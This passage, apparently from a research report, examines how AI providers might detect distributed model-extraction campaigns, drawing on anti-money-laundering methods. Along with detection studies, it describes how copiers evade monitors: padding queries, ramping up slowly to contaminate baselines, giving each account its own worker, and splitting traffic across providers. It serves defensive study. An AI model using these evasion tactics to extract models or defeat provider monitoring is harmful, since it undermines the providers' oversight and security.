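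It couldn't check every possible group, because there are more than 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 accounts from 10,000. Instead, it started with one customer and kept adding whichever one raised the group's score most. But five unrelated customers who send many queries may together learn as much as five who are colluding, so a high score doesn't show collusion. A language model also has no tree to measure customers' knowledge against.

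*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that checks each query separately, so a copier gains nothing by splitting queries between accounts. For four of the five image models tested, it detected more than 90 percent of the copier's pictures, because they had little to do with the model's task. The filter would fail against a copier who collected relevant pictures, and would be of little use for a general chatbot, which has no irrelevant topics. Atli and colleagues concluded that even if a provider analysed customers' past queries, "highly distributed Sybil attacks are unlikely to be detected."

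### Comparing a batch of queries with normal traffic

One way around the problem is to ignore accounts altogether. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, take 1,500 incoming queries, from however many accounts, and test whether the mixture looks normal. They first run each query through a sentence encoder, a small model that turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare the incoming queries, *x*, with a batch of normal past queries, *y*, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

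$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here *k* is the similarity between two queries, and the bars denote averages over all pairs. If both batches contain the same mixture of topics, queries from different batches are about as similar as queries from the same batch, and the result is close to zero. If a tenth of the incoming queries are medical exam questions, those questions resemble one another more than they resemble normal traffic, and the result rises.

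Liu and colleagues set the threshold by comparing normal batches with each other 1,000 times and choosing the value that only 5 percent of the comparisons exceeded. The provider therefore needs no examples of extraction to set it.

They tested the method on 14 pairings of copiers' queries with normal ones. The copiers' queries came from four published extraction methods and included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text based on Wikipedia. The test raised a false alarm on 0.3 percent of normal batches. It caught 59 percent of batches in which a copier sent 5 percent of the queries, 94 percent when the copier sent 10 percent, and all of them when the copier sent 25 percent or more. PRADA's original method did no better than chance on the same kind of text, flagging 52 percent of honest customers and 49 percent of copiers.

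The test requires large batches. On five of the pairings, when a copier sent 5 percent of the queries, it caught 74 percent of batches of 1,500 but only about 1 percent of batches of 100.

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the normal queries in the test came from the same pools as those that set the threshold. Real traffic changes from week to week. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the test, run on real weekly chat traffic with a target of 1 percent false alarms, had an actual rate of 11.6 percent.

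A campaign may also be a much smaller part of a large provider's traffic. If a provider answered 500 million queries a day (an invented figure), Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million a day would have been about 0.6 percent of them. And when a batch triggers an alarm, the provider still doesn't know which accounts to investigate.

### Accounts that lean the same way

Khilar, an independent researcher, also tried to find the accounts. The study assumes that the provider couldn't connect them using payment, network and device records, and so has only the queries.

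The traffic came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar used about a million English messages from 98,331 internet addresses over 56 weeks, treating each address as an account. Khilar then added an artificial campaign of 50 accounts to samples of each test week's traffic. Together these accounts sent about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 each, which is no more than a typical honest user in the sample sent. In the main tests, the campaign's queries were maths problems from a public dataset.

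The monitor first gives each account a topic fingerprint, a list of numbers that summarises what it asked about. It adjusts the fingerprint for what users asked in the previous four weeks, so that a popular topic doesn't make an account look unusual. Then it compares every pair of accounts. If *y*ₐ and *y*ᵦ are two adjusted fingerprints, after subtracting that week's average, their similarity is

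$$R_{ab} = \frac{y_a \cdot y_b}{\lVert y_a \rVert \, \lVert y_b \rVert}$$

The similarity is near 1 if the two accounts differ from normal in the same direction and near 0 if their differences are unrelated. The size of the differences doesn't affect it, which matters if the copier mixes ordinary queries with his own. Suppose an account that sends only maths questions differs from normal by ten units in the direction of maths. If the copier replaces half of its queries with everyday requests, the difference shrinks to about five units but is still towards maths, so the account's similarity to his other accounts changes much less.

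The monitor next picks out the group of accounts that most strongly lean the same way, using the leading eigenvector of the table of similarities. The group scores high if its queries concentrate on a broad topic without being near-copies of one another. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is higher than 99 percent of the scores from earlier weeks.

Khilar calls this version hollowed selection because it leaves out each account's comparison with itself. An earlier version, the two-scale test, included that comparison and accounted for the size of each difference. A single honest user who asked only about chemistry homework could then divert it from the campaign.

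In the 24 weeks that Khilar used to develop the monitor, methods that judged accounts one at a time caught at most 1 percent of the campaigns. The two-scale test caught 93 percent of campaigns that used the maths dataset and 62 percent of those that used a programming dataset. It caught only 1 percent of those that used Alpaca, a collection of instructions on many subjects, presumably because ordinary users also ask about many subjects.

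When the two-scale test detected a campaign, 94 to 100 percent of the accounts it flagged belonged to that campaign. But it flagged only 12 to 31 percent of the campaign's accounts. The provider would need another way to find the rest, such as the timing analysis in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026).

### One test on 17 later weeks

Repeatedly adjusting a monitor and checking it against the same 24 weeks may fit it to the quirks of those weeks. Khilar therefore stopped making changes and ran the finished monitor once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, using only earlier weeks to set the thresholds. The table shows how often each version raised an alarm. Multi-outlier selection is a variant of hollowed selection that scores up to 20 groups instead of one.

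| Traffic | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Campaign of dataset maths problems | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Same campaign, half padded with real users' prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign of real users' prompts, half of them maths | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Campaign of random real prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three versions caught the simplest campaign in most weeks, but they raised false alarms at about twice the 1 percent rate Khilar had aimed for. Only hollowed selection still caught padded campaigns, and its detection rate rose to 96 percent when it examined every sufficiently active account in the week instead of a sample.

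The two-scale test caught 21 percent of padded campaigns in the development weeks but none in the later test, which shows why the later test was worthwhile. Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the study's experiments and published the outcomes, including the 74 that failed, so the paper is unlikely to report only flattering results.

### Honest users who act together

Ordinary users also ask similar things at the same time. Hundreds of students may have the same homework due on Friday, or a company's staff may all use the same template. Any monitor that searches for unusual groups will find some of these harmless ones. To avoid false alarms every week, the provider has to set the threshold above nearly all of these groups' scores, and a campaign that scores lower will go undetected. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier.

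The barrier depends only on honest traffic, so a provider can measure it without having seen a campaign. It also changes over time. In the development weeks, the main measure of coordination between honest accounts' topics was only 1.14 times as high as it would have been if Khilar had shuffled the queries between accounts at random. In the later weeks it was 2.22 times as high.

The barrier is absolute if some honest users behave exactly as the campaign does. Suppose such a group appears in a proportion π of weeks. A monitor that reads only queries can't tell it from the campaign, so if it catches the campaign with probability *P*, it also raises a false alarm with probability *P* whenever the honest group appears. Across all weeks, this group alone causes false alarms at a rate of π*P*. If the provider will accept a rate of at most α, then

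$$\pi P \le \alpha, \quad \text{so} \quad P \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If honest users act like the campaign in 10 percent of weeks, and the provider allows false alarms in 1 percent of weeks, it can catch the campaign at most 10 percent of the time. It could raise this limit to 50 percent by accepting false alarms in 5 percent of weeks. Better software could raise the limit only if it used other information as well as the queries.

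Few honest groups will match a campaign exactly, and any lasting difference gives the provider a chance to accumulate evidence. If an average week provides an amount of evidence *D* (technically, the relative entropy between weeks with and without the campaign), the best possible test needs about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

weeks to detect it. With α at 1 percent and *D* at 0.5, that is about nine weeks. A copier who imitates ordinary users more closely reduces *D* and gains time. He doesn't need to stay hidden forever, only until he has enough answers.

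### What does hiding cost the copier?

A campaign that escapes detection still fails if the student model learns nothing from it. Khilar therefore trained small student models on the questions and answers each campaign would have collected, and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

The main student, SmolLM2-360M, solved 3.5 percent of the problems before training. It gained 7.5 percentage points from 1,000 queries in the maths dataset, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000. Early detection is important because the first queries add the most, while the last 7,000 added less than one point per thousand. The monitor usually caught the unpadded campaign in its first week, but by then the campaign had sent 1,640 queries, enough for a gain of about 8.8 points, more than half the gain from 10,000.

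When the copier padded half the campaign with real users' prompts, the student gained 24 to 48 percent less, depending on the number of queries. The padding taught the student nothing useful, so the copier wasted half his queries.

To escape hollowed selection more reliably, an attacker needs prompts that are both useful to him and typical of ordinary users. Khilar tried two ways of getting them. The first campaign used real WildChat prompts, half of them about maths, and gained 2.2 points from 3,000 queries, compared with 10.4 for the dataset campaign. For the second, a language model rewrote 5,000 maths problems in the style of WildChat users, but a classifier accepted only 395 of the rewrites as genuine. Khilar then selected from all the rewrites to match real maths prompts as closely as possible, which left the equivalent of only 151 different prompts. This campaign gained 4.4 points,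 42 percent of the dataset campaign's gain. No campaign that evaded every version of the monitor gained more.

Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in one of their 14 pairings. A copier who chose less conspicuous queries reduced detection from 84 percent to between 70 and 78 percent when he sent 5 percent of the traffic, but the accuracy of his copy fell from 76 to 67 percent.

Khilar also calculates how much a copier could collect without being noticed by an ideal monitor that already knew which accounts to watch. If a proportion *p* of honest users' queries would be useful to him, and he sends *n* queries in total, he can safely add only about

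$$\sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

useful queries to the *pn* that honest users would have sent anyway. In WildChat, 1.48 percent of queries were about maths. Over twelve weeks, a campaign of 19,680 queries could therefore include the normal 291 or so about maths and only about 51 more. Sending four times as many queries would merely double the 51. A real monitor doesn't know which accounts to watch, so a real copier could take more.

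The 42 percent figure is a weak guide to what a large laboratory would lose by hiding. It comes from one small student model, trained twice, and a gain of 4.4 points was only about 18 of the 400 test problems. The answers came from datasets instead of a live model. The model that rewrote the problems had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the companies accused of copying Claude have far better ones. They could probably produce many more convincing prompts, or buy real ones.

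Hiding may not reduce what the student learns at all if it already has most of the skill. Another student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gained 9.8 points from 100 maths prompts and did no better with 900. It was apparently learning how to set out its answers, and padding the prompts did not measurably reduce its gain. A copier who needs only 100 answers can get them from one account in an afternoon.

### A few accounts among very many

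In the main tests, the campaign's 50 accounts made up between 14 and 50 percent of the accounts the monitor examined. In a pool of 100,000 accounts, they would make up 0.05 percent. When the campaign's share was 2.5 percent or less, Khilar found no version of the monitor that reliably caught campaigns while keeping false alarms near the target.

Khilar combined accounts from different weeks to create larger populations. The two-scale test caught every campaign when the copier had 20 percent of the accounts and none when he had 0.5 percent. Even at 0.5 percent, the copier's accounts would have exceeded the threshold if the monitor had scored them as a group, but with more honest accounts to choose from, the monitor picked the wrong group.

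Multi-outlier selection found 93 to 100 percent of unpadded campaigns in populations of up to 10,000, but only when Khilar used the test data to set the threshold, which a provider couldn't do. With a threshold that a provider could set, the best version raised false alarms 5 percent of the time. Khilar estimates that multi-outlier selection would flag about 160 honest accounts a week in a population of 100,000.

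Dividing a large population into small batches doesn't help either. If each batch contains only one of the copier's accounts, the monitor has no other account to match it with. In 352 tests of this kind, every version failed. A provider might do better by first narrowing the search to accounts with some other suspicious feature, such as the disposable e-mail addresses and virtual payment cards that Alibaba's accounts shared. If few honest customers had both, the campaign would make up a much larger share of the remaining accounts.

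### Campaigns that grow slowly

A monitor that learns from recent traffic can learn to treat a campaign as normal. Khilar tested this by increasing a campaign gradually over the eight weeks before the test. Hollowed selection then caught it 32 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent when the campaign began abruptly. The other two versions caught it 2 percent of the time or less.

A long traffic history offers little protection. The threshold is the score that only 1 percent of past traffic exceeded, so the campaign can raise it by contaminating slightly more than 1 percent of that traffic. Liu and colleagues' method has the same weakness. When a copier's queries made up 5 percent of the supposedly normal traffic, false alarms rose to 63 percent, and the test caught almost no batches in which the copier had sent 5 percent of the queries.

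A bank that judges deposits by a customer's recent activity could likewise miss someone who pays in slightly more cash each month. Comparing against an older record can help detect gradual growth, but it can also cause false alarms because what honest users ask about changes too. In the development weeks, a fixed reference raised the two-scale test's detection of a slowly growing campaign from 12 to 44 percent, with 5.2 percent false alarms.

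### Benchmarks, templates and real people's questions

The monitor detects a group of accounts with an unusual shared interest, whatever their reason. Companies often run standard sets of questions, called benchmarks, to compare models before choosing one. In the later weeks, when ten honest accounts worked through the problems in one benchmark, GSM8K, the three versions of the monitor raised an alarm between 87 and 100 percent of the time. Banks have the same difficulty with the restaurant that deposits $9,000 a day.

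Benign coordination may be more common among API customers than in WildChat, which consists of people chatting. Businesses use software that sends thousands of requests built from the same template, and these could raise the barrier considerably. WildChat's internet addresses are also a rough substitute for accounts, since people can share an address or use several. The main tests left out accounts with fewer than ten queries in a week, which a patient copier might use to avoid detection. Only the providers have the records to measure benign coordination in API traffic.

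Templates like Alibaba's repeated instruction can also reveal a copier. When Khilar put a fixed template in front of the maths problems, the two-scale test caught 94 percent of the campaigns in the development weeks. Alibaba could presumably have varied the wording once it realised the risk.

Relays, and campaigns like Xiaomi's that replay users' conversations, are harder to detect. Real users supply the prompts, so the companies behind these campaigns get convincing and useful ones without having to invent them or add padding. If honest customers who ask the same sorts of things are present every week, π is 1, and a provider that allows 1 percent false alarms can catch the relay only 1 percent of the time, which is no better than flagging accounts at random.

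A relay's traffic might still differ from honest customers' traffic, for example because one account carries several people's conversations at once. A provider could also go beyond reading queries, perhaps by slowing suspected accounts at random times to see whether their work moves elsewhere. Khilar did not simulate a relay and considers doing so the most important remaining experiment.

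## Can network and timing analysis link accounts that look unrelated?

Network and timing analysis can link some accounts that look unrelated, but both work much better when investigators already know a few of the accounts. Banks have an advantage because a payment between two accounts is itself a link. An AI provider has to infer links from indirect evidence such as payment cards, network addresses and when requests arrive.

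### How a bank builds a network

A bank first has to work out which of its records belong to the same person. It might list one customer as "Jana Novak, 14 Mill Lane" on a current account and "J. Novak, 14 Mill Ln" on a loan. In a process called entity resolution, software compares names, birth dates, phone numbers and identification numbers, and merges records that match well enough. If the software misses a match, the bank may not add Ms Novak's cash deposits together. It can also merge the records of two strangers named John Smith, whose ordinary deposits may then look like structuring.

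The bank then links customers who share an address, phone number or device, and accounts that pay each other or the same third party. Nie and colleagues point out that tracing money through several accounts is slow in the relational databases banks have traditionally used, because the computer has to match separate tables of customers, accounts and transactions at every step. Graph databases store the links directly, which makes tracing easier.

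Suppose the woman with $45,000 and her five helpers all use one bank. On Monday each helper deposits $9,000 in cash. By Thursday each has transferred $8,800 to the woman's cousin, who pays $22,000 to a car dealer and $22,000 to a builder. On a diagram, five lines run into the cousin's account and two run out. Another line joins two of the helpers because they gave the bank the same phone number. Five similar sums that reach one account and leave it within days look unusual, even though each deposit looked ordinary on its own.

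Investigators call this shape gather-scatter. They also look for scatter-gather, in which one account pays several others that all pay the same destination, and for circles that bring money back to where it started. Honest people's payments form these shapes too. Five flatmates might send their rent to a sixth, who pays the landlord and the electricity company. To tell the flatmates from the helpers, the bank has to look at other details, such as whether the payments recur every month and whether the money began as cash.

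### How well do network methods detect laundering?

Nie and colleagues cite network-based systems with F1 scores above 98 percent on benchmark datasets. F1 combines precision, *P*, with recall, *R*, the share of criminal cases that a detector finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best-known public data, which come from Bitcoin's open ledger, support a more modest view. In *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019) worked with Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, to release data on 203,769 transactions linked by 234,355 flows of money. Elliptic labelled 2 percent of the transactions illicit and 21 percent lawful, and left the rest unlabelled. The data cover 49 periods about two weeks apart. Weber and colleagues trained their models on the first 34 periods and tested them on the last 15.

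The best of the standard models was a random forest, in which many decision trees vote, with a precision of 96 percent, a recall of 67 percent and an F1 of 0.79. Without information about neighbouring transactions, its F1 fell to 0.69, so that information helped. But neural networks designed to learn from the graph of transactions had F1 scores of only 0.63 to 0.72.

A dark market, a hidden website for illegal goods, closed during the 43rd period. Every model did poorly afterwards, even a random forest that Weber and colleagues retrained after each period with the correct answers. Perhaps the models had learned what that market's payments looked like, which helped little in recognising other crimes. A detector trained on one reseller's accounts could also do poorly when another reseller takes over.

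Later work on these data turned out to be too optimistic. Elliptic++, an extension of the dataset, contains 55 summary figures for each of more than 822,000 Bitcoin addresses. In *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026) found that these figures covered an address's whole history, including payments made after the point when a model was supposed to judge it. A random forest scored 0.846 with this later information and 0.291 without it, no better than a much simpler method. Liang and colleagues also describe an audit that found a similar flaw in the original dataset, so the 2019 scores may be too high as well.

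Bitcoin may also be a poor guide to banking. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) suggests that Bitcoin transactions may be "qualitatively different" from bank transactions. But banks rarely release their data, and their labels are incomplete because launderers who were never caught count as honest customers.

Some researchers therefore invent the data. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) describes a generator, built at IBM, that produces artificial transactions and records which ones are laundering. The SynthAML dataset contains over 16 million artificial transactions and 20,000 alerts. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) reports that the dataset is based on confidential records from the bank Spar Nord. Artificial data make it easy to compare detectors fairly, but a high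 score may mean only that a detector has learned the programmers' assumptions about how launderers behave.

### Accounts that never pay each other

The payments to the cousin connected the five helpers. API accounts don't pay one another, so a provider has no such record to follow. It has to use other signals to link accounts, but honest customers can share any of these signals, and careful copiers can avoid sharing them.

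| Shared feature | Innocent explanation | Why a campaign's accounts might not share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | An employer pays for its staff | Virtual cards can give each account its own number |
| Network address | Many people use one office or campus network | Proxy services spread traffic over many addresses |
| Request metadata | Popular software sends the same details for everyone | The accounts run through several suppliers' software |
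| E-mail domain | Millions of people use the same e-mail service | Merchants obtain accounts from many sources |
| Timing | A company divides its work among its own accounts | Each account works independently |

Weak signals can add up. In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter worked out how to combine them when matching records. If *m*ᵢ is the probability that two accounts with the same controller share feature *i*, and *u*ᵢ is the probability that two other accounts do, then

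$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \prod_i \frac{m_i}{u_i}$$

for the features that the two accounts share. Suppose a campaign controls 500 of a provider's 100,000 accounts. The chance that two accounts picked at random both belong to it is about 1 in 40,000. Suppose also that sharing a rare e-mail domain is 50 times as common among the campaign's pairs as among other pairs, sharing a virtual-card issuer 20 times and opening within the same hour 40 times. A pair that shares all three has its odds multiplied by 40,000, which makes it roughly an even bet that both accounts belong to the campaign.

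These ratios are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if the features are independent. Customers in one country may favour the same card issuer and e-mail service and sign up at the same time of day. Multiplying the ratios would then count much the same evidence three times.

No provider has published labelled records of abuse, so nobody outside the providers can measure the real ratios. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) instead simulates abuse campaigns that draw on a shared pool of network addresses, devices and e-mail domains, which more skilled operators reuse less. A detector then judges each session, partly by how many accounts share its address or device.

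The detector scored 0.993 against the true labels, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.313 against the labels a real safety team would probably have, which were late, incomplete and sometimes wrong. The simulated team eventually identified only 10 percent of distillation sessions, typically after about 90 days. A provider could therefore mistake a good detector for a bad one. But the 0.993 comes from a simulation that Lee designed, in which the average distillation campaign had about 12 accounts, and the detector didn't try to group accounts into campaigns.

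### Taking turns

Somebody who spreads queries over many accounts needs software to choose the account for each request. Khilar, in the November paper on timing, calls this software the dispatcher. It can leave a pattern in when requests arrive and when their answers finish, and a provider can record both times without reading the requests or answers.

A copying program usually runs several workers, each of which sends a request, waits for the whole answer and then sends another. If eight workers share 40 accounts and take them in turn from one list, at most eight accounts are busy at once. Those accounts are next to each other on the list, so the activity moves through the 40 accounts in order.

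One of Khilar's measures compares the group's total activity with that of its members. If *X*ᵢ is the number of requests in progress on account *i*, and *N* is the total for the group, then

$$R = \frac{\text{Var}(N)}{\sum_i \text{Var}(X_i)}$$

where Var, the variance, measures how much a number fluctuates. For 40 unrelated customers, *R* is about 1. With eight workers, individual accounts keep starting and stopping, but the total stays fairly steady because a worker that leaves one account soon starts on another. If the workers choose accounts at random and are each busy 80 percent of the time, *R* is about 0.2.

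The provider can also check whether hand-offs between accounts happen more often than chance would explain. In a hand-off, a request starts on one account within a second of an answer finishing on another. It can estimate the number of workers too. If a group of accounts sends two requests a second, and each worker takes four seconds to get an answer and send the next request, there must be about eight workers.

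### From a few accounts to the rest

These patterns are most useful to a provider that has already caught part of a campaign, perhaps through its queries or a shared payment card. Khilar calls the known accounts the seed. The software checks whether any other account tends to be busy when the seed is idle, to start just after the seed's answers finish, or to be busy at the same time as the seed. It chooses among these tests by setting aside each seed account in turn and checking which test would have found it again.

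Khilar reports the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen account from the campaign ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In a live test, Khilar ran a small language model with 742 accounts, 400 of which imitated independent people. The software started with 20 percent of each group's accounts, and the table shows how well it ranked the rest of the group after 20 minutes. Some rows give a range because Khilar ran the test with two ways of balancing the load between servers.

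| How the group assigned its requests | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random among an honest company's ten accounts | 1.00 |
| To two accounts at once, keeping the faster answer | 0.98 |
| By a fixed rule based on the task's ID | 0.94 |
| At random among 40 accounts | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| To another account whenever the provider refused a request | 0.79 to 0.81 |
| To one account for up to 60 seconds, then another | 0.64 to 0.74 |
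| To each account in turn from a shared list | 0.72 |

Four of the seven arrangements scored 0.92 or more. In an earlier run, groups of AI agents that kept one account for a whole task scored 0.5, so the seed did not help.

A high AUC can still leave many honest accounts near the top of the ranking. With 3,000 unrelated accounts and an AUC of 0.95, an average of 150 of them would rank above a randomly chosen campaign account. In the earlier run of 703 accounts, Khilar took as many top-ranked accounts as the group contained. For a group that chose accounts at random, with an AUC of 0.97, 72 percent of the accounts taken belonged to the group. That is accurate enough to give investigators a list to check, but not to ban accounts automatically.

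Query topics can also help link unknown accounts to known ones. In the October paper on queries, Khilar started with 30 percent of a campaign's 50 accounts and added the 50 accounts that leaned most strongly towards the same topics. This recovered 96 to 100 percent of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000. The conditions were favourable, since Khilar knew the campaign's size and set the thresholds using the test data. Only 35 of the campaign's accounts were left to find, so at least 15 of the 50 added accounts must have been honest.

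Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, had earlier linked colluding customers of image-recognition models with over 91 percent accuracy. They measured how each customer's pictures differed from the model's training pictures, because copiers who choose pictures by the same method tend to send ones that differ in similar ways. Like Atli and colleagues' filter, this approach suits a model with a narrow subject better than a general chatbot.

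### Two relays in real traffic

Chutes, a public service for running AI models, has released a year of anonymised request records. Khilar used one hour of these records to adjust the timing software, then ran it unchanged on two other hours. Since nobody knows which Chutes accounts belong to campaigns, Khilar added 11 simulated groups to each hour. Expansion from a 20 percent seed worked about as well as in the live test, with AUCs of 0.94 to 1.00 for the four arrangements that had done best there.

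The software also found a real group. In the first hour, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. Random assignment would probably have produced a gap of about 60 requests between the busiest and least busy accounts, rather than 8. The software classified the group as a relay that used its accounts in turn. A second relay, in another hour, had 56 accounts with 167 to 175 requests each. Khilar doesn't know who ran either relay or whether they broke any rules.

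The software missed the second relay when it searched all 3,069 accounts. Khilar found it only by searching again among the 867 accounts with fairly heavy use. In none of the three hours did a search of all accounts without a seed find the simulated group that took its accounts in turn. Khilar estimates that such a search needs a time of about

$$T = \frac{\kappa^2 N \tau}{\theta^2}$$

Here *N* is the number of accounts, *τ* is how long an account's activity stays predictable, *θ* is the strength of the group's pattern, and *κ* is a correction for how uneven real traffic is. For the 46-account relay among 3,014 accounts, the formula gives 59 minutes, and the software found the relay with a full hour of data. If the formula holds for larger populations, finding the same relay among 100,000 accounts would take about 33 hours.

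Many campaigns may send too few requests per account for this kind of analysis. Khilar included only Chutes accounts with at least ten requests in the hour. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 35 an hour at the campaign's peak, but those in Moonshot's relay averaged six a day. Unless the relay's accounts sent their requests in bursts, an hour of timing data would contain almost nothing about them.

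Even busy campaigns can escape detection. If every account has its own worker, the provider's records look the same as those of many honest customers who each run one program, and no timing test can separate them. A relay that spreads its users' requests over accounts at random can be equally hard to distinguish. Khilar simulated an attacker who knew about every test. Hiding reduced the attacker's speed by about 40 percent when usage limits were tight and only a few workers could run, but barely reduced it when the limits were loose.

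### The company that looks the same

Timing can show that accounts share software, but not what that software is for. In the live test, the detection software found the honest company, which divided one queue of work among ten of its own accounts, more easily than any other group, and classified it as the same type as a campaign that chose accounts at random.

This matters most when a provider searches without a seed. If there are *c* campaigns and *b* honest groups that share work in this way, and the search finds them all, its precision is

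$$\frac{c}{c+b}$$

If there were ten honest groups for every campaign, about 9 percent of alarms would concern a campaign. A provider can quickly rule out a company whose accounts all appear on one bill. Resellers and teams that share access through separately registered accounts are harder to rule out. Each of the three Chutes hours contained one real group that rotated its accounts, though some or all of these groups may have been legitimate.

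Starting from an account already suspected of extraction avoids many of these false alarms. But if the provider suspects an honest company by mistake, the same software will lead it to the rest of the company's accounts.

### Delaying answers to see who reacts

A provider can also create a timing pattern deliberately. In Khilar's test, the provider's software flips a secret coin for each request and, on heads, delays the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds. A worker waiting for that answer starts its next request slightly later, even if it sends that request from another account. The timing of an unrelated customer's next request doesn't depend on the coin.

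The provider compares the start times after heads with those after tails. It then randomly reassigns the heads and tails thousands of times in software to see how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. Because the provider chose the delays at random, a homework deadline or a busy afternoon cannot bias the result.

In two live runs, the test linked separate halves of every group whose workers waited for each answer, moved freely between accounts and didn't pause for long between requests. None of the 50 groups of simulated independent people in either run gave a result that would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But the test also linked the honest company's accounts. It failed when workers paused irregularly between requests, and it didn't link the accounts of either simulated relay, because a relay forwards its users' requests without waiting for earlier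 answers to finish. A copier could also notice a delay at the end of an answer, although spreading the delay over the whole answer made it much harder to detect.

The delay does little harm. When Khilar applied it to everyone, answers took 76 milliseconds longer on average, which added about 1 percent to the typical wait on a heavily loaded server. Khilar recommends using the delay only on accounts already under suspicion.

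Usage limits allow a similar test without further burdening honest users. When the provider refuses a request because an account has reached its limit, a dispatcher may immediately try another account. In the live test, groups that did this started a request on another account within 0.3 seconds of a refusal far more often than chance would explain.

A harsher test is to slow service to a suspected group of accounts at random times and see whether its work moves to other accounts. Suppose a provider slows the group's service in six weeks chosen at random from twelve. There are 924 ways to choose the six weeks, so if the other accounts are unrelated to the group, the chance that their six busiest weeks exactly match the slowed weeks is 1 in 924.

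Khilar simulated this kind of test with WildChat traffic, and it caught every campaign that moved its throttled work to other accounts. It also raised an alarm 82 to 98 percent of the time for an honest team whose software switched to backup accounts when the main ones slowed down. Any honest customer in a suspected group would get slower service during the throttled weeks. The simulated test lasted twelve weeks. Anthropic measured Alibaba's campaign from May to July, so the campaign would have been almost over by the time such a test finished.

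## Who sees a pattern that is spread across companies?

Usually nobody sees the whole pattern. A company can compare the accounts in its own records, but a reseller may hide the people behind an account, and a copier may use several companies at once. Banks have both problems too. They check the foreign banks whose customers they serve indirectly, report suspicions to a government agency and sometimes share information with one another. AI companies have begun to share information too, but with weaker legal protection and no agency that collects reports from all of them.

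### The customer behind the customer

Under the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, an American bank must assess the risk of any foreign bank that holds a correspondent account with it. The American bank considers the foreign bank's business, how the foreign bank expects to use the account and how well its home country supervises it. For some riskier foreign banks, the American bank must also find out whether the account is nested, meaning that other banks use it through the foreign bank, and take reasonable steps to learn which ones. It may not directly or indirectly serve a shell bank, which has no physical presence anywhere.

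The American bank doesn't learn from these checks who the foreign bank's customers are, and the Treasury and bank regulators said in 2016 that American banks have no general duty to investigate those customers. The American bank must still monitor the payments. Transfers of $3,000 or more must carry the sender's name and address, but the sender may be a shell company.

At Danske Bank, Denmark's largest, the checks failed because the bank lied. Its Estonian branch attracted customers from Russia and other former Soviet countries by letting them move large sums with little oversight. Between 2008 and 2016, the branch sent $160 billion through American banks for its foreign customers. The American banks had asked about the branch but depended on Danske for honest answers, and according to the Justice Department, Danske misled them about the branch's controls and the risk its customers posed.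 In December 2022, Danske pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit $2 billion.

### Clouds, aggregators and resellers

A model provider often knows even less about the people it serves indirectly. How much it can see depends on how they reach the model.

| Route to the model | Who deals with the end user | What the model's developer can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer | The account and its queries |
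| Cloud platform | The cloud company | Perhaps only summary figures |
| Aggregator | The aggregator | Queries from the aggregator's account |
| Unauthorised reseller | The reseller | Queries from what look like ordinary customers |

An aggregator sells access to many developers' models through one account. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI warn that some aggregators automatically obscure information about their users. Cloud companies can also limit what developers see, but they have a better reason, because many businesses use a cloud platform to keep their data from others. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for running AI models, Amazon doesn't share customers' prompts or answers with the models' developers, though it may give the developers anonymised figures from its abuse classifiers. A developer would struggle to find an extraction campaign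 on such a platform without the cloud company's help.

The published requirements for resellers are much lighter than those for correspondent banks. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to resell Claude without its approval, and OpenAI's forbid them to trade API keys. Amazon asks companies that want to use Claude on Bedrock to describe their business and how they plan to use the model. Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs both have an optional field where a business can send a coded identifier for each of its users. The identifier is a little like the sender's name on a bank transfer, and would let the provider ban one abusive user without cutting off the whole business. But a dishonest reseller can leave the field empty or invent the codes. Contracts with approved resellers are private and may require more.

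These terms do little about the relays that resell Claude cheaply in China, because the relays don't ask for approval. A bank knows that a correspondent account belongs to another bank, but an AI provider may first have to discover that a customer is a reseller.

### Nine hundred queries in four places

Suppose a competitor deals directly with four providers. Each reviews any customer who sends more than 1,000 queries a day, and he sends 900 a day to each. Even if every provider has linked all his accounts on its own service, none reviews him. He collects 3,600 answers a day, or 108,000 in 30 days. If the providers added up his queries, he would pass a joint limit of 1,000 on the first day.

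To add them up, the providers must know that they are dealing with the same person. Each could convert his e-mail address or card number into a hash and compare it with the others' hashes. A hash is a code that is always the same for the same input but is hard to convert back. The hashes would match if he used the same card everywhere, but if he used different details at each provider, he would look like four unrelated customers and the providers would never calculate the total.

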